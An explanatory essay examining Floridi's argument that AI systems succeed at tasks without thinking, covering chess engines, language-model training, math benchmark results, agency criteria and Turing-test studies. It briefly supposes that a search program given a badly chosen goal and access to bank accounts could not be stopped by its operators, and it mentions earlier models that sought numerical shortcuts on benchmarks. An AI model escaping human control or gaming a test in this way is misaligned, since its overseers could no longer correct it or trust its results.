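# Machines that outperform humans without thinking: whether they count as intelligent, and why it matters for AI risk

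## What does it mean for a machine to do a task better without thinking?

Computers now beat people at chess, at finding routes through a city and at a good deal of mathematics, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes them intelligent. In 2015 the BBC made an animation about the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea that people have had to accept that they are no longer the only smart agents in a world of information. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, Floridi objected that the film's ending equated "better at accomplishing tasks" with "better at thinking". He had argued only that digital technologies do more and more things better than people by processing more and more data, not that they think better. He compared the difference to the one between a person and a dishwasher when washing dishes.

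A person washing dishes sees dried egg on a fork and scrubs it off. A dishwasher gets the fork clean by spraying hot water and detergent over everything, whether or not there is egg on it. Nobody supposes that the dishwasher thinks, so the example is easy to accept. But it proves little about machines such as chess programs and chatbots, because people disagree about whether they resemble a dishwasher in this respect.

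Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the main terms of this dispute in several senses, so this section defines them. *Task performance* is how well a system achieves a stated result, regardless of what happens inside it. A dishwasher performs well if the plates come out clean. *Thinking* is the inner process of forming, relating and testing ideas, as when a cook who has run out of eggs works out what else might bind the batter. *Understanding* is a grasp of what symbols or situations mean and how things relate to each other, which is different from producing the right output. A tourist may get coffee by reading a sentence aloud from a phrasebook without understanding any of the words.

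*Consciousness* is subjective experience, such as what a person has when tasting coffee. The cup presumably has none. Philosophers dispute whether thinking requires consciousness, so a finding about one does not settle the other. *Agency*, in the thin sense used here, is the capacity to act on the world and adapt to what happens. A robot vacuum cleaner shows it by backing away from a chair leg and going around.

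*Intelligence* has two senses, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them. In the performance sense, a system is intelligent if it achieves goals well across many situations. A program that played chess, diagnosed illnesses and planned journeys well would qualify, however it did so. In the process sense, a system is intelligent only if it gets its results in the right way, for example through understanding, so a pupil who copied every correct answer from a neighbour would not qualify. Floridi uses both senses in a single paragraph, writing that people are "not the only smart agents around" but that the artefacts that outperform them are "no cleverer than a toaster". These claims are consistent only if "smart" describes results and "clever" describes how they come about.

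### Four separate claims

On one page of the same essay Floridi asserts four things that other writers, too, often run together:

1. Machines outperform people at many tasks.
2. They do so without thinking.
3. So they are not intelligent.
4. So they pose no danger of their own, and the real danger is that people will misuse them.

He moves from the dishwasher to the conclusion that "any apocalyptic vision of AI is just silly" in a couple of sentences, which leaves gaps in the argument. Anyone can check whether a machine outperforms people by giving both the same task. Showing that the machine does not think requires evidence about what happens inside it and a view of what thinking is. The conclusion that it is not intelligent follows only if intelligence is a matter of process. The conclusion that it is not dangerous in itself also assumes that an unintelligent thing can do great harm only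 through human misuse.

A phone plays chess better than a chess master, as Floridi says, and hardly anyone would deny it. But someone could accept this and still argue that the phone thinks about chess. The program tries out a move, finds that the opponent's reply would win a bishop, and discards the move. When a grandmaster does this in her head, everyone calls it thinking. Anyone who denies that the phone thinks has to name something the grandmaster has and the phone lacks, such as a grasp of what winning is, and then show that it is part of thinking and does not merely accompany it. The best-known attempt is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for symbols he cannot read.

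Someone could also agree that nothing in the phone counts as thought and still call it intelligent at chess, because it finds strong moves in positions that no player has ever met. That person might still refuse to call the phone intelligent without qualification, but the reason would be that it can only play chess, not that it doesn't think.

Finally, one can accept that the phone neither thinks nor has intelligence, but deny that this makes it safe. It beats whoever plays against it, even though it does not think. The program is harmless because it can only name a move. If a company connected a similar search program to its bank accounts or machinery and gave it a badly chosen goal, what the program did would depend on the goal, the connections and the strength of the search. Floridi could reply that the company was at fault, and that this is what he means by human misuse. That would establish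 who was to blame, but it would not show that the people in charge could stop the program once it was running.

### How a chess engine and a language model produce their outputs

A chess engine combines search with evaluation. It lists every legal move in the current position, then every legal reply, then every answer to each reply. A typical middle-game position allows about 35 moves, so looking ahead one move for each side yields some 1,200 positions, two moves 1.5 million, and three 1.8 billion. Since no computer can follow most games to the end, the engine stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. A simple one counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, subtracts the opponent's total, and adjusts for such things as an exposed king. The engine then works back to the current position, taking the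 highest number wherever it is to move and the lowest wherever the opponent is. If one move wins a pawn but allows a reply that wins a knight, it is worth 1 − 3 = −2, so the engine will instead play a quiet move worth 0. Once the engine finds one reply that makes a move worse than another it has already evaluated, it can skip the remaining replies to that move, which avoids most of the computation. Many engines now replace the hand-written evaluation with a neural network, a formula whose numbers come from training on examples, but they still search.

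A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that predicts text. The text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", it gives most of the probability to "Paris". The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. In the first stage of training, developers train the network on a very large amount of text, mostly written by humans. At each point in the text, the training procedure computes the error as −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The error is 0.69 if p was 0.5 and 0.11 if p was 0.9. The procedure then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

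A network trained only to predict text may continue a question with another question, so developers then train it by reward. The model makes many attempts at a task. A person, another model or an automatic check scores them, and the training procedure makes the token sequences that scored well more probable. Mathematics suits this method because its answers are right or wrong, as the newspaper Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* notes in passing. Models trained this way write out long working before answering, and often abandon an approach halfway. We can't tell from the training method alone whether this working amounts to thinking. Programmers wrote the procedure that a classic chess engine follows and know what each part does, but nobody wrote the procedure a language model uses to answer a question, so researchers have to look inside the network to find it. The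 claim that a machine succeeds without thinking is therefore easier to defend for a chess engine on a phone than for current language models.

### How far machine performance has come

The usual starting point is May 1997, when Deep Blue, an IBM computer that could examine some 200 million positions a second, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in New York. Machines remained worse than schoolchildren at mathematics for much longer. About five years ago, OpenAI gave the same simple word problems to children between nine and twelve and to one of its models; the children scored 60% and the model 55%, according to Mint. The yardstick in 2026 is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains and uses to test new models. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6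 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Epoch AI measured 31% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June, according to the same outlet's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% and solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 100% in a run that began on 29 September, if LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a website that relays Epoch AI's data file, has copied the figure correctly.

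Scores from before and after June 2026 come from slightly different tests. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems that month and removed 7, leaving 43, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). These changes are far too small to explain a rise from 5% to almost 100% in fourteen months. A bigger concern is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see part of it. When Epoch AI tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. The model solved 25% of those and 55% of the ones Epoch AI had held back, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. This is the opposite of what one would expect if access had inflated the score, although the numbers are small and the test was the older version.

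The scoring rule matters more for the question of thinking. Under Epoch AI's rules, a model may reason at length and run code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, so FrontierMath measures only task performance, and a lucky conjecture earns as much as a derivation. When Tier 4 launched, AI models had between them solved three problems, and 量子位 reports that their solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but that the models had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier AIs had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own. This is one expert's opinion of one solution, but he could form it only by reading the working, because a successful shortcut would have earned the same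 score.

The machines' record is harder to interpret on problems that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five AIs on 68 open problems from a collection named after the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. The AIs had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a right answer without a valid argument earned nothing. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four AIs solved none. No human had solved these problems, so the low score does not show that the machines are worse than people, but it does show that they succeed much less often when a test demands a full proof of something new.

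On 6 October 2026, OpenAI claimed that a model it has not released had solved at least 372 long-standing maths problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that the company gave its agents 4,000 problems, that it has not said which ones they failed to solve, and that only 127 of the solutions come with code that guarantees their logic. Mathematicians will probably need years to work out what the rest contain. In September, after an earlier claim about the same model, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published an open letter opposing the use of open problems to test new models. They worried that a solution can close a line of inquiry without giving anyone new techniques, questions or understanding.

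## What does Floridi argue, and how well does it hold?

The Fields medallists worried that a machine could settle a problem without helping anyone understand it better. Luciano Floridi has held since at least 2014 that digital machines never understand what they do, and he has a theory of why they succeed anyway. His early examples were a chess program and a robot vacuum cleaner; by 2023 he was writing about ChatGPT. His conclusion hardly changed over that time, but his reasons for it did, and some of them have held up better than others.

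### The argument in eight steps

Most of the argument comes from three short texts. One is the 2015 essay with the dishwasher. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (2016), an article for the Financial Times, Floridi gave a reason for thinking that computers have no minds. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), which he finished three months after ChatGPT came out, he applied the argument to large language models. Put together, it runs as follows:

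1. Digital computers are versions of the Turing machine, a mathematical model that sets the limits of what a computer can do.
2. A Turing machine has no understanding, consciousness or intuitions.
3. So no digital computer thinks or understands, whatever results it gets.
4. Computers nonetheless do more and more tasks better than people.
5. They succeed because people have made the world easier for them, and because they have more data, more speed and better algorithms.
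6. So a thing can act successfully without being intelligent.
7. Success of this kind is no step towards true artificial intelligence, which nobody knows how to begin to build.
8. So there is no reason to fear a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. The serious risk is that people will misuse their technology.

Floridi's argument depends heavily on step 2, but he gives it only one short paragraph in a newspaper article. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a paper tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules, such as "on reading a 1 in state 3, write a 0, move left and go to state 5". Alan Turing used it to prove that there are calculations no such device can carry out. He didn't prove anything about whether it could understand. Step 2 seems obvious if you picture the head moving along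 the tape, because you are picturing only a single rule at work. You wouldn't find understanding by watching a single nerve cell fire either, yet people understand things. Floridi would have to show that no arrangement of such steps, however large, adds up to understanding, and he doesn't try to in the article.

In 2023 Floridi made the more specific claim that language models work on the formal structure of texts and not on their meaning, so they do statistically what people do semantically. On this view, a model that completes "The capital of France is" has learned which words tend to go together and has no notion of a city. Researchers can investigate this claim by looking inside the network, and they might find that it is false. The argument from Turing machines doesn't depend on such evidence.

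### Between the two Churches

In his 2015 essay, Floridi made fun of two camps. One, the "Church of Singularitarians", believes that a superintelligence will probably appear in the foreseeable future, that it may come to dominate humanity, and that people alive today have a duty to prevent this or make sure it turns out well. Floridi thought this was no more plausible than an alien invasion, and that it distracted people from famine, poverty and environmental disaster. He granted that humanity would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but said the same would be true if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse did.

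Floridi used a joke from The Economist to argue against assuming that exponential growth will continue. The average turkey grew from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds, so if the trend continues, turkeys will be as big as people within 150 years. Growth that looks exponential often flattens out, and believers in superintelligence who argued from the steady doubling of transistors on a chip had no answer to that. But the joke doesn't show where a curve will flatten. A biologist could explain why a turkey can't weigh as much as a person. For computers, Floridi mentioned only the physical limit on how small transistors can get. He himself wrote in the Financial Times that the number of transistors measures computing power, not intelligence. If so, the end of that growth doesn't show how capable machines can become.

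The other camp is the "Church of AItheists", whose members reason that computers are Turing machines, that Turing machines only manipulate symbols, and that AI therefore doesn't exist and can't cause any problems. Floridi agreed with much of this but not with the last part, because machines without minds still change how people think about privacy, friendship, war and political power. He compared this to the changes that followed Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, because after Turing people can no longer see themselves as the centre of the world of information. This is the strongest part of his middle position, since few would now dispute that technology can transform a society whether or not it thinks.

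Floridi's claims about minds are shakier. In 2015 he called true AI "not logically impossible" and listed the argument from Turing machames among the AItheists' dogmas. A year later he used that argument himself. If no Turing machine can understand anything, then no program on a digital computer could be true AI, and on this point he agrees with the AItheists. He can hold both views only if true AI would have to run on something other than a digital computer. He also cited Turing's remark that the question whether machines can think is too meaningless to discuss, then answered it a few lines later by saying that our machines are not conscious or intelligent.

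One of the AItheists Floridi had in mind was John Searle, who had taken him for a believer in true AI. In 2014 The New York Review of Books printed an exchange of letters about Searle's review of *The 4th Revolution*, the book in which Floridi first compared Turing to Copernicus at length. Floridi protested that his "smart" technologies were ordinary artefacts, and that what mattered was how much our surroundings let them achieve. The rest of the quarrel was about information. Floridi argued that the information in a train timetable depends on both the message and the receiver, just as whether something is food depends on both the substance and the eater. Grass is food for a cow but not for a person, and sand is food for nobody. Searle answered that all information depends on conscious minds, and exists either in someone's thoughts or, in a derivative way, in books and computers.

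Neither Floridi nor Searle thought that a computer understands the timetable it displays. But Floridi's view raises the question of what makes something the right kind of receiver, and Searle's doesn't. Suppose an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, reads the timetable and books the last train that will arrive before a meeting. It has used the timetable much as a traveller would. Searle can say there is no information for the agent because it isn't conscious. Floridi has to say what else the agent lacks, but in his letter he says only that such technologies have no understanding or "semantic skills".

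### Enveloping

Until 2023, Floridi explained the success of machines mainly by *enveloping*, his term for reshaping an environment so that machines can succeed in it without understanding. His standard example is the industrial robot, which builds cars in a space designed around it.

Suppose a manufacturer wants a robot to weld car doors. In an ordinary garage it would fail, because the doors lie at odd angles, the light changes and people walk past. But a robot arm is very good at returning to the same point thousands of times a day, so engineers build a place where that is enough, with a fence to keep people out, a conveyor that brings a door at fixed intervals, and clamps that hold each door in exactly the same position. The arm now welds faster than a person could, and it never has to find the door, because the engineers have already done the part of the job that requires understanding.

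Floridi took the word "enveloping" from robotics and later widened its meaning. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* opens a set of essays on his 2023 book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, one of which quotes him describing enveloping as translating difficult tasks into complex ones. A difficult task, such as tying a shoelace, takes skill, while a complex task takes a lot of computation. Computers can do a lot of computation but have little skill, so the translation is worthwhile even if the complex version takes a million times more calculation.

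A game such as chess is completely enveloped. Its rules define every possible move, whereas the rules of football only forbid some of the things players might do with a ball. A program can therefore play chess against itself indefinitely and learn from games no human ever played, as AlphaZero did. Floridi concluded that AI will become the best player in the world at any task people can turn into a game of this kind.

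A current example is the self-driving laboratory, where an AI system designs chemistry or materials science experiments and a robotic platform carries them out. The philosopher Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, observes that the system generates hypotheses and plans experiments, which only researchers used to do. But it can run only the experiments that its robotic arm and instruments allow, and it often designs them by a predetermined method. Like the engineers in the car factory, the chemists have found out what the machine can do and arranged the room so that it needs no other abilities.

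### Where nobody built the setting for machines

In his replies for Syndicate, Floridi wrote that AI does remarkably well in artificial domains such as chess but struggles in natural ones. In his terms, language is much more like football than like chess, because people wrote their letters, novels and forum posts for one another, not for computers, and filled them with jokes, spelling mistakes and unstated assumptions. It's hard to see how he could fit chatbots' success with language into this account.

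A defender might say that the internet is the envelope, because people typed, scanned and uploaded much of what they knew into a form that machines can process. In 2015 Floridi did describe enveloping as wrapping the world in devices, applications and data. This explains where the training text came from, but not how a network gets from that text to a sensible answer about a tenant whose landlord wants to evict her parrot, if nobody has written about such a case. Users can ask anything they like, whereas the clamps in the factory put every door in the same place.

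Floridi doesn't use the word "enveloping" in the 2023 paper. He attributes the success of language models to the growth of data, the speed of calculation and better algorithms. He also changed his mind about memory. In 2015 he wrote that memory, by which he meant algorithms and immense datasets, outperforms intelligence when a machine lands an aircraft or finds the cheapest fridge. By 2023 he objected to a well-known comparison of language models with parrots, because the models restructure their training data into new texts and don't just repeat it. He preferred to compare them to a lazy student who assembles a coherent essay from a dozen references without understanding much.

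This change weakens the argument more than Floridi acknowledges. Enveloping could explain a machine's success without intelligence because it put the cause outside the machine, in the clamps and the conveyor. If better algorithms explain the success, at least part of the cause is inside the machine. A critic can then ask what the algorithms do and whether some of it deserves to be called thinking, and the car factory example no longer helps answer that.

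Mathematics and software lie between chess and conversation. A proof in Lean is a game in Floridi's sense, because the rules determine which steps are legal. Training by reward and FrontierMath's scoring also rely on checkable answers. All of this is enveloping, and it probably helps explain why the machines improved so much faster at mathematics than at tasks like plumbing. But a checker can only reject bad proofs, not produce good ones. Even with Lean, the best AI solved only two of the 68 open Erdős problems, so a perfectly enveloped setting can still leave nearly all of the difficulty in place.

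Programmers built tools to check their own code decades before language models could use them. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, rejects code that breaks the language's rules, and automatic tests catch some other mistakes. But no compiler can check whether an AI agent has done what a customer meant by "make the checkout page less confusing".

### Thermostats, earthquakes and toasters

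If AI systems aren't intelligent, Floridi needs another word for what they are, and he chose "agents". He and Jeff Sanders had set out three criteria for artificial agents in a 2004 paper. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) summarises them. *Interactivity* means that a system affects its environment and the environment affects it. *Autonomy* means that it functions without direct external control. *Adaptability* means that it learns from past interactions and changes its behaviour. Here is how three machines do:

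| | Interactivity | Autonomy | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes. It senses the temperature and switches the boiler on or off. | Partly. Nobody has to operate it, but it does nothing until the temperature or the setting changes. | No. It follows the same rule for ever. |
| Chess engine | Yes. It takes in the opponent's move and answers it. | Yes, within a game. It chooses its moves without help. | Not if people wrote its evaluation by hand: it can lose the same way twice. An engine with a neural network adapts during training. |
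| AI agent | Yes. It reads files, runs programs and receives the results. | Mostly. It carries out many steps from one instruction. | Yes, within a task: after an error it can try something else. Its weights usually stay the same from one task to the next. |

In the 2023 paper, Floridi puts the most weight on adaptability. He was struck that ChatGPT had improved on its predecessor through training by reward, and so could "learn" to do better without having to be intelligent. He contrasted it with a sea wave, which changes the beach but can't learn to change it in a better way.

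Floridi can use the wave to answer one of van Lier's objections. She argues that his notion of an agent is so broad that it explains nothing, and quotes the 2004 paper's remark that on its basic definition "there is no difference between Jan and an earthquake", Jan being a human. She would be right if he had only that definition, but he also has a test of adaptability, which an earthquake fails because it doesn't learn from earlier ones. Her objection does hold for the word "agent" on its own. Floridi applies it to almost anything that has effects, so any explanation has to come from adjectives such as "artificial" or "intelligence-free".

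Other critics accept the three criteria for the sake of argument and find things that meet them but don't seem to be agents. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus's tentacles meet all three. A tentacle reacts to what it touches, moves without waiting for the brain and adjusts to what happens, yet it is part of an agent, the octopus. The criteria may be missing goals. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* points out that Floridi and Sanders don't require an agent to pursue any, although people usually build machines for a purpose.

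Floridi's criteria for agency are also easy to meet. A thermostat that records when a family turns the heating up and then changes its schedule meets them, because it interacts, runs by itself and learns. This is a problem for Floridi even if "smart" describes only a machine's results and "no cleverer than a toaster" describes only how it produces them. He can't use "intelligence" to explain how this thermostat differs from an AI agent that can repair a company's software, because in his view neither has any. He wrote in 2016 that a Turing machine has less intelligence than a mouse, and in 2023 he thought that any AI would envy a parrot's. He can't use "agency" either, because both machines meet the criteria. The AI agent obviously has much more of something than the thermostat does, and since most people call it "intelligence", Floridi needs a different word for it.

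### From a new kind of agency to horsepower

In 2025 Floridi published a paper on the multiple realisability of agency. Philosophers call a property multiply realisable if very different things can have it, as a sundial and a phone can both tell the time. If agency is like that, bees, companies and computer programs can all be agents, and being built differently from a person doesn't rule out an AI system. But one can then ask why intelligence shouldn't be multiply realisable too. Floridi and Sanders's criteria for agency concern only what a system does, whereas Floridi makes understanding a condition of intelligence. He can define the words this way, but he still has to show that a machine can't have understanding, which depends on step 2 or on what researchers find inside the networks.

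*Esto no es inteligencia* (Floridi, 2026), the Spanish translation of a 2025 Italian book, gathers and revises earlier work, and its first part is the fullest statement of the theory. Floridi now argues that people think AI is intelligent because engineers describe machines as if they were minds, saying that a network "learns" or "remembers", while brain scientists describe minds as if they were machines, saying that the brain "stores" and "processes". In his view, each habit makes the other look natural, and together they feed both the investment bubble he believes is inflating and stories about an ultra-intelligence that brings on the apocalypse. He also conjectures that AI which generates text and images is fallible by nature, because of a trade-off between certainty and scope. A pocket calculator is reliable but does only sums, while a chatbot will attempt anything and sometimes get it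 wrong. This may be true, but it can't show that chatbots lack intelligence, since people also attempt many things and get some of them wrong.

Floridi's diagnosis explains how people could come to believe in intelligent machines even if there were none, but it doesn't show that there are none. People might describe a machine in mental terms out of habit or because the terms fit, and we can't tell which by studying the habit.

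Floridi uses a better image in the preface, where he expects that people will soon use "AI" as they now use "HP". Nobody checks an engine for hooves or a mane to find out how much horsepower it has. He means that people will keep the name but stop expecting a mind behind it. But his opponents could use the same image. Horsepower is a unit of power, equal to about 746 watts, and an engine delivers power in exactly the same sense as a horse does. If intelligence is like horsepower, a machine could really have it without anything like a brain. So the image helps Floridi only if intelligence, unlike power, depends on how a thing gets its results.

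Floridi's position on danger seems unchanged in the book from 2015. He says in the preface that the book contains no speculation about hypothetical scenarios, which he leaves to futurologists, "our new astrologers". In *La differenza fondamentale by Luciano Floridi*, a review of the Italian edition, Montanucci (2026) similarly takes the book's message to be that the critical challenge lies in how humans design, govern and deploy these technologies, not in AI itself.

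### Does a language model act at all?

Van Lier denies that we have separated agency from intelligence, because language models don't act by themselves. A model writes nothing until someone prompts it, and it writes nothing worth reading unless the prompt is good and someone checks the result. She quotes Floridi's own advice that users must learn to write good prompts and check the results. So a meaningful text is produced by a human and a model together, with the human supervising, and the pair's intelligence comes from the human.

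Van Lier concedes, though, that the model itself "can generate texts without understanding". That is Floridi's claim about the model, and it remains true even if the user counts as part of the agent. Floridi also wouldn't deny that there is intelligence somewhere in the process, since enveloping means that people do the understanding so that the machine doesn't have to. They disagree instead about what counts as part of the agent. Van Lier's answer suited the chatbots of 2023 better than it suits AI agents that work through a long task from one instruction. The user of such an agent is like a taxi passenger, who chooses the destination and occasionally checks the route but doesn't drive. Van Lier herself wrote that systems that deserve to be called agents might arrive in the near future.

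For her, some things must be "up to" an agent, as it's up to a person whether to take a walk. A self-driving laboratory chooses its next experiment, but one could also describe that as automation at a higher level, and she leaves the question open. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, are more definite. They hold that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they operate within rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives. This is more convincing about a thermostat than about an AI agent, which gets a new objective in ordinary language every time someone types one. The agent gets its objectives from other people, but so does an employee. If the objection is that no AI system sets its own ultimate goals, Floridi can agree and still call such a system an agent, because he doesn't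 require agents to have goals.

Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, raises a more damaging objection, because he challenges adaptability. He quotes Floridi's claim that ChatGPT can improve its behaviour without being intelligent, and replies that it doesn't improve by itself, because firms with billions of dollars at stake monitor and direct the whole process. This was a fair description of how ChatGPT learned, since people scored its answers and engineers decided when to train it again. If adaptability means improvement from one version to the next, then it is OpenAI that does the adapting. Floridi would do better to rely on adaptation within a task, as when an AI agent runs a program, reads the error message and fixes the fault without anyone at the company taking part. But this is a more modest ability than the one that impressed him.

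In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject an assumption that Floridi shares with much of AI research, that agency is purely a property of an individual. Wong (2025) complains that Floridi and many others assume that artificial systems can act. That isn't quite fair to Floridi, who has offered criteria for agency since 2004, but those criteria only determine which things he will call agents. They don't show that these things act in the sense that a person does and a falling stone doesn't. The speaker in PhilTech Talks' *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency* cautiously concludes that it's best to define AI in a way that leaves open whether it has agency.

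Floridi comes nearest to answering these critics in his reply to Alessandro Blasimme, another contributor to the Syndicate symposium. He says that calling AI a form of agency makes it easier to analyse the moral effects of AI systems and design solutions, while keeping these systems distinct from human moral agents. He adds that work on distributed agency, in which people and machines produce a result together, offers further insights. In the 2026 book, he similarly writes that the decision-maker may be an autonomous AI system rather than a human supervisor, and that developers, users and other AI systems influence it. So he could accept most of what van Lier and Carrigan say about the people involved, but he could not then say without qualification that the machine acts successfully with no intelligence behind it.

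### "Not a step towards the moon"

Floridi has made one claim that could be tested by later developments in AI. In 2016 he wrote that existing smart technologies are no more a step towards full AI than climbing a tree is a step towards the moon. On this view, these technologies can improve, but improving them will not lead to full AI.

His evidence was how badly computers handled conversation. At the 2015 Loebner Prize, an annual competition in which programs try to pass for human, a judge wrote that a car could not fit in a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small. The program that won the consolation prize replied that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. Floridi saw no progress since the tricks of the 1960s. The year before, he had offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the competition's gold medal by July 2018. None did. But by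 March 2023, Floridi wrote that the texts of language models are often indistinguishable from what humans could produce.

He then pointed to other failures. Language models struggled with simple mathematics, and ChatGPT gave a silly answer when he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. He noted that it had stopped making this mistake by the time he published. Three and a half years later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the mathematics problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. If failures like these were evidence that the machines understand nothing, Floridi has lost much of his evidence. If they were only illustrations, the machines' successes don't weaken his case, but it then depends entirely on what goes on inside them.

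Floridi was right that some narrow systems were not steps towards more general AI. Deep Blue's hand-written rules for judging chess positions led to nothing resembling a chatbot, and the Roomba, which he said would never book itself a holiday with his credit card, still only cleans floors. But AlphaZero learned chess from rewards, and developers now use related methods to train language models to do mathematics, write software and carry out long tasks. An AI agent with a browser and a card number can book a holiday, though for its user and not for itself. In 2015, Floridi listed several fictional machines as true AI, "the real thing, not Siri", including Samantha, the voice in the film *Her*. She begins by chatting with her owner and sorting his e-mail, both of which software can now do.

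Floridi was wrong if full AI means a machine that performs well across many kinds of task, because the technologies of the past decade were plainly steps towards it. He may still be right if full AI means a machine that understands what it is doing, and no test score could show that he was wrong about that.

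## Can intelligence be defined by performance alone?

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested that people stop arguing about whether machines think and instead judge machines by how well they perform. Later researchers turned this suggestion into definitions of intelligence precise enough to calculate with. If one of these definitions is right, a machine that does well enough at enough tasks is intelligent, however it does them, so Floridi's distinction between doing a task better and thinking better loses most of its importance.

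### What Turing asked instead

Turing's paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", starts from the question "Can machines think?" He thought the words "machine" and "think" made the question too unclear to answer, so he replaced it with one about a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer a third player's questions in writing. The man tries to pass for the woman, while the woman tries to help the questioner work out which is which. Turing asked whether questioners would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version researchers mostly use now, a person and a machine both claim to be human.

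The written answers hide the machine's body and voice, which have nothing to do with thinking. The questioner may also bring up almost any subject, so a program that can only play chess will soon fail.

Turing offered his test as a clearer question to replace "Can machines think?", though people often take it as a definition on which whatever passes the test thinks. He predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. He allowed that a machine might fail the test and still think, in a way very unlike a person's. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of what it felt. Turing answered that nobody can check what another person feels either. He didn't deny that consciousness is mysterious, but he thought we could say whether a machine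 thinks without solving that mystery first.

### What GPT-4.5 passed

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first solid pass in the three-player version of the test. In each game, a questioner chatted with a person and a machine at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was human. The researchers recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, and analysed 1,023 games. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the questioner took it for the human, so random guessing would give 50%.

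| System | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The test included ELIZA to check that the questioners were paying attention, and mostly they were. Turing's forecast requires only that questioners be wrong 30% of the time, so GPT-4.5 would have passed even with minimal instructions. To beat the human players, it needed the persona instructions, which told it to act as a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who writes fewer than five words at a time and doesn't pretend to know much.

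The persona shows how much the test now differs from what Turing had in mind. He imagined questioners setting sums and chess problems, but in this experiment 61% of games involved small talk and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. Questioners who picked a player as human because it *didn't* know something were among the most accurate, so a model that answers every question brilliantly is likely to be identified as a machine. Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures how humanlike a system is, and that intelligence alone is no longer enough to pass it.

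They also suggested that a shared culture might help people spot machines. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that Finnish language and culture would make imitation harder, but its judges named the human correctly in 17 of 36 games, wrongly in 16, and couldn't decide in three. With so few games, the judges may still have been somewhat better than chance, but the result makes it less likely that GPT-4.5 succeeded only because American small talk is easy to imitate.

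### A formula for general performance

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that needed no human judge and could apply to a person, a dog or a chess program. They collected definitions by psychologists and other experts and boiled them down to a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they wrote this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

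Here π is the agent being measured. An environment, μ, is anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas printing a long random string takes a program about as long as the string itself. The formula multiplies each expected reward by the weight 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit of complexity, and adds up (Σ) the results over every environment that a computer could simulate. The total, Υ, is the agent's intelligence.

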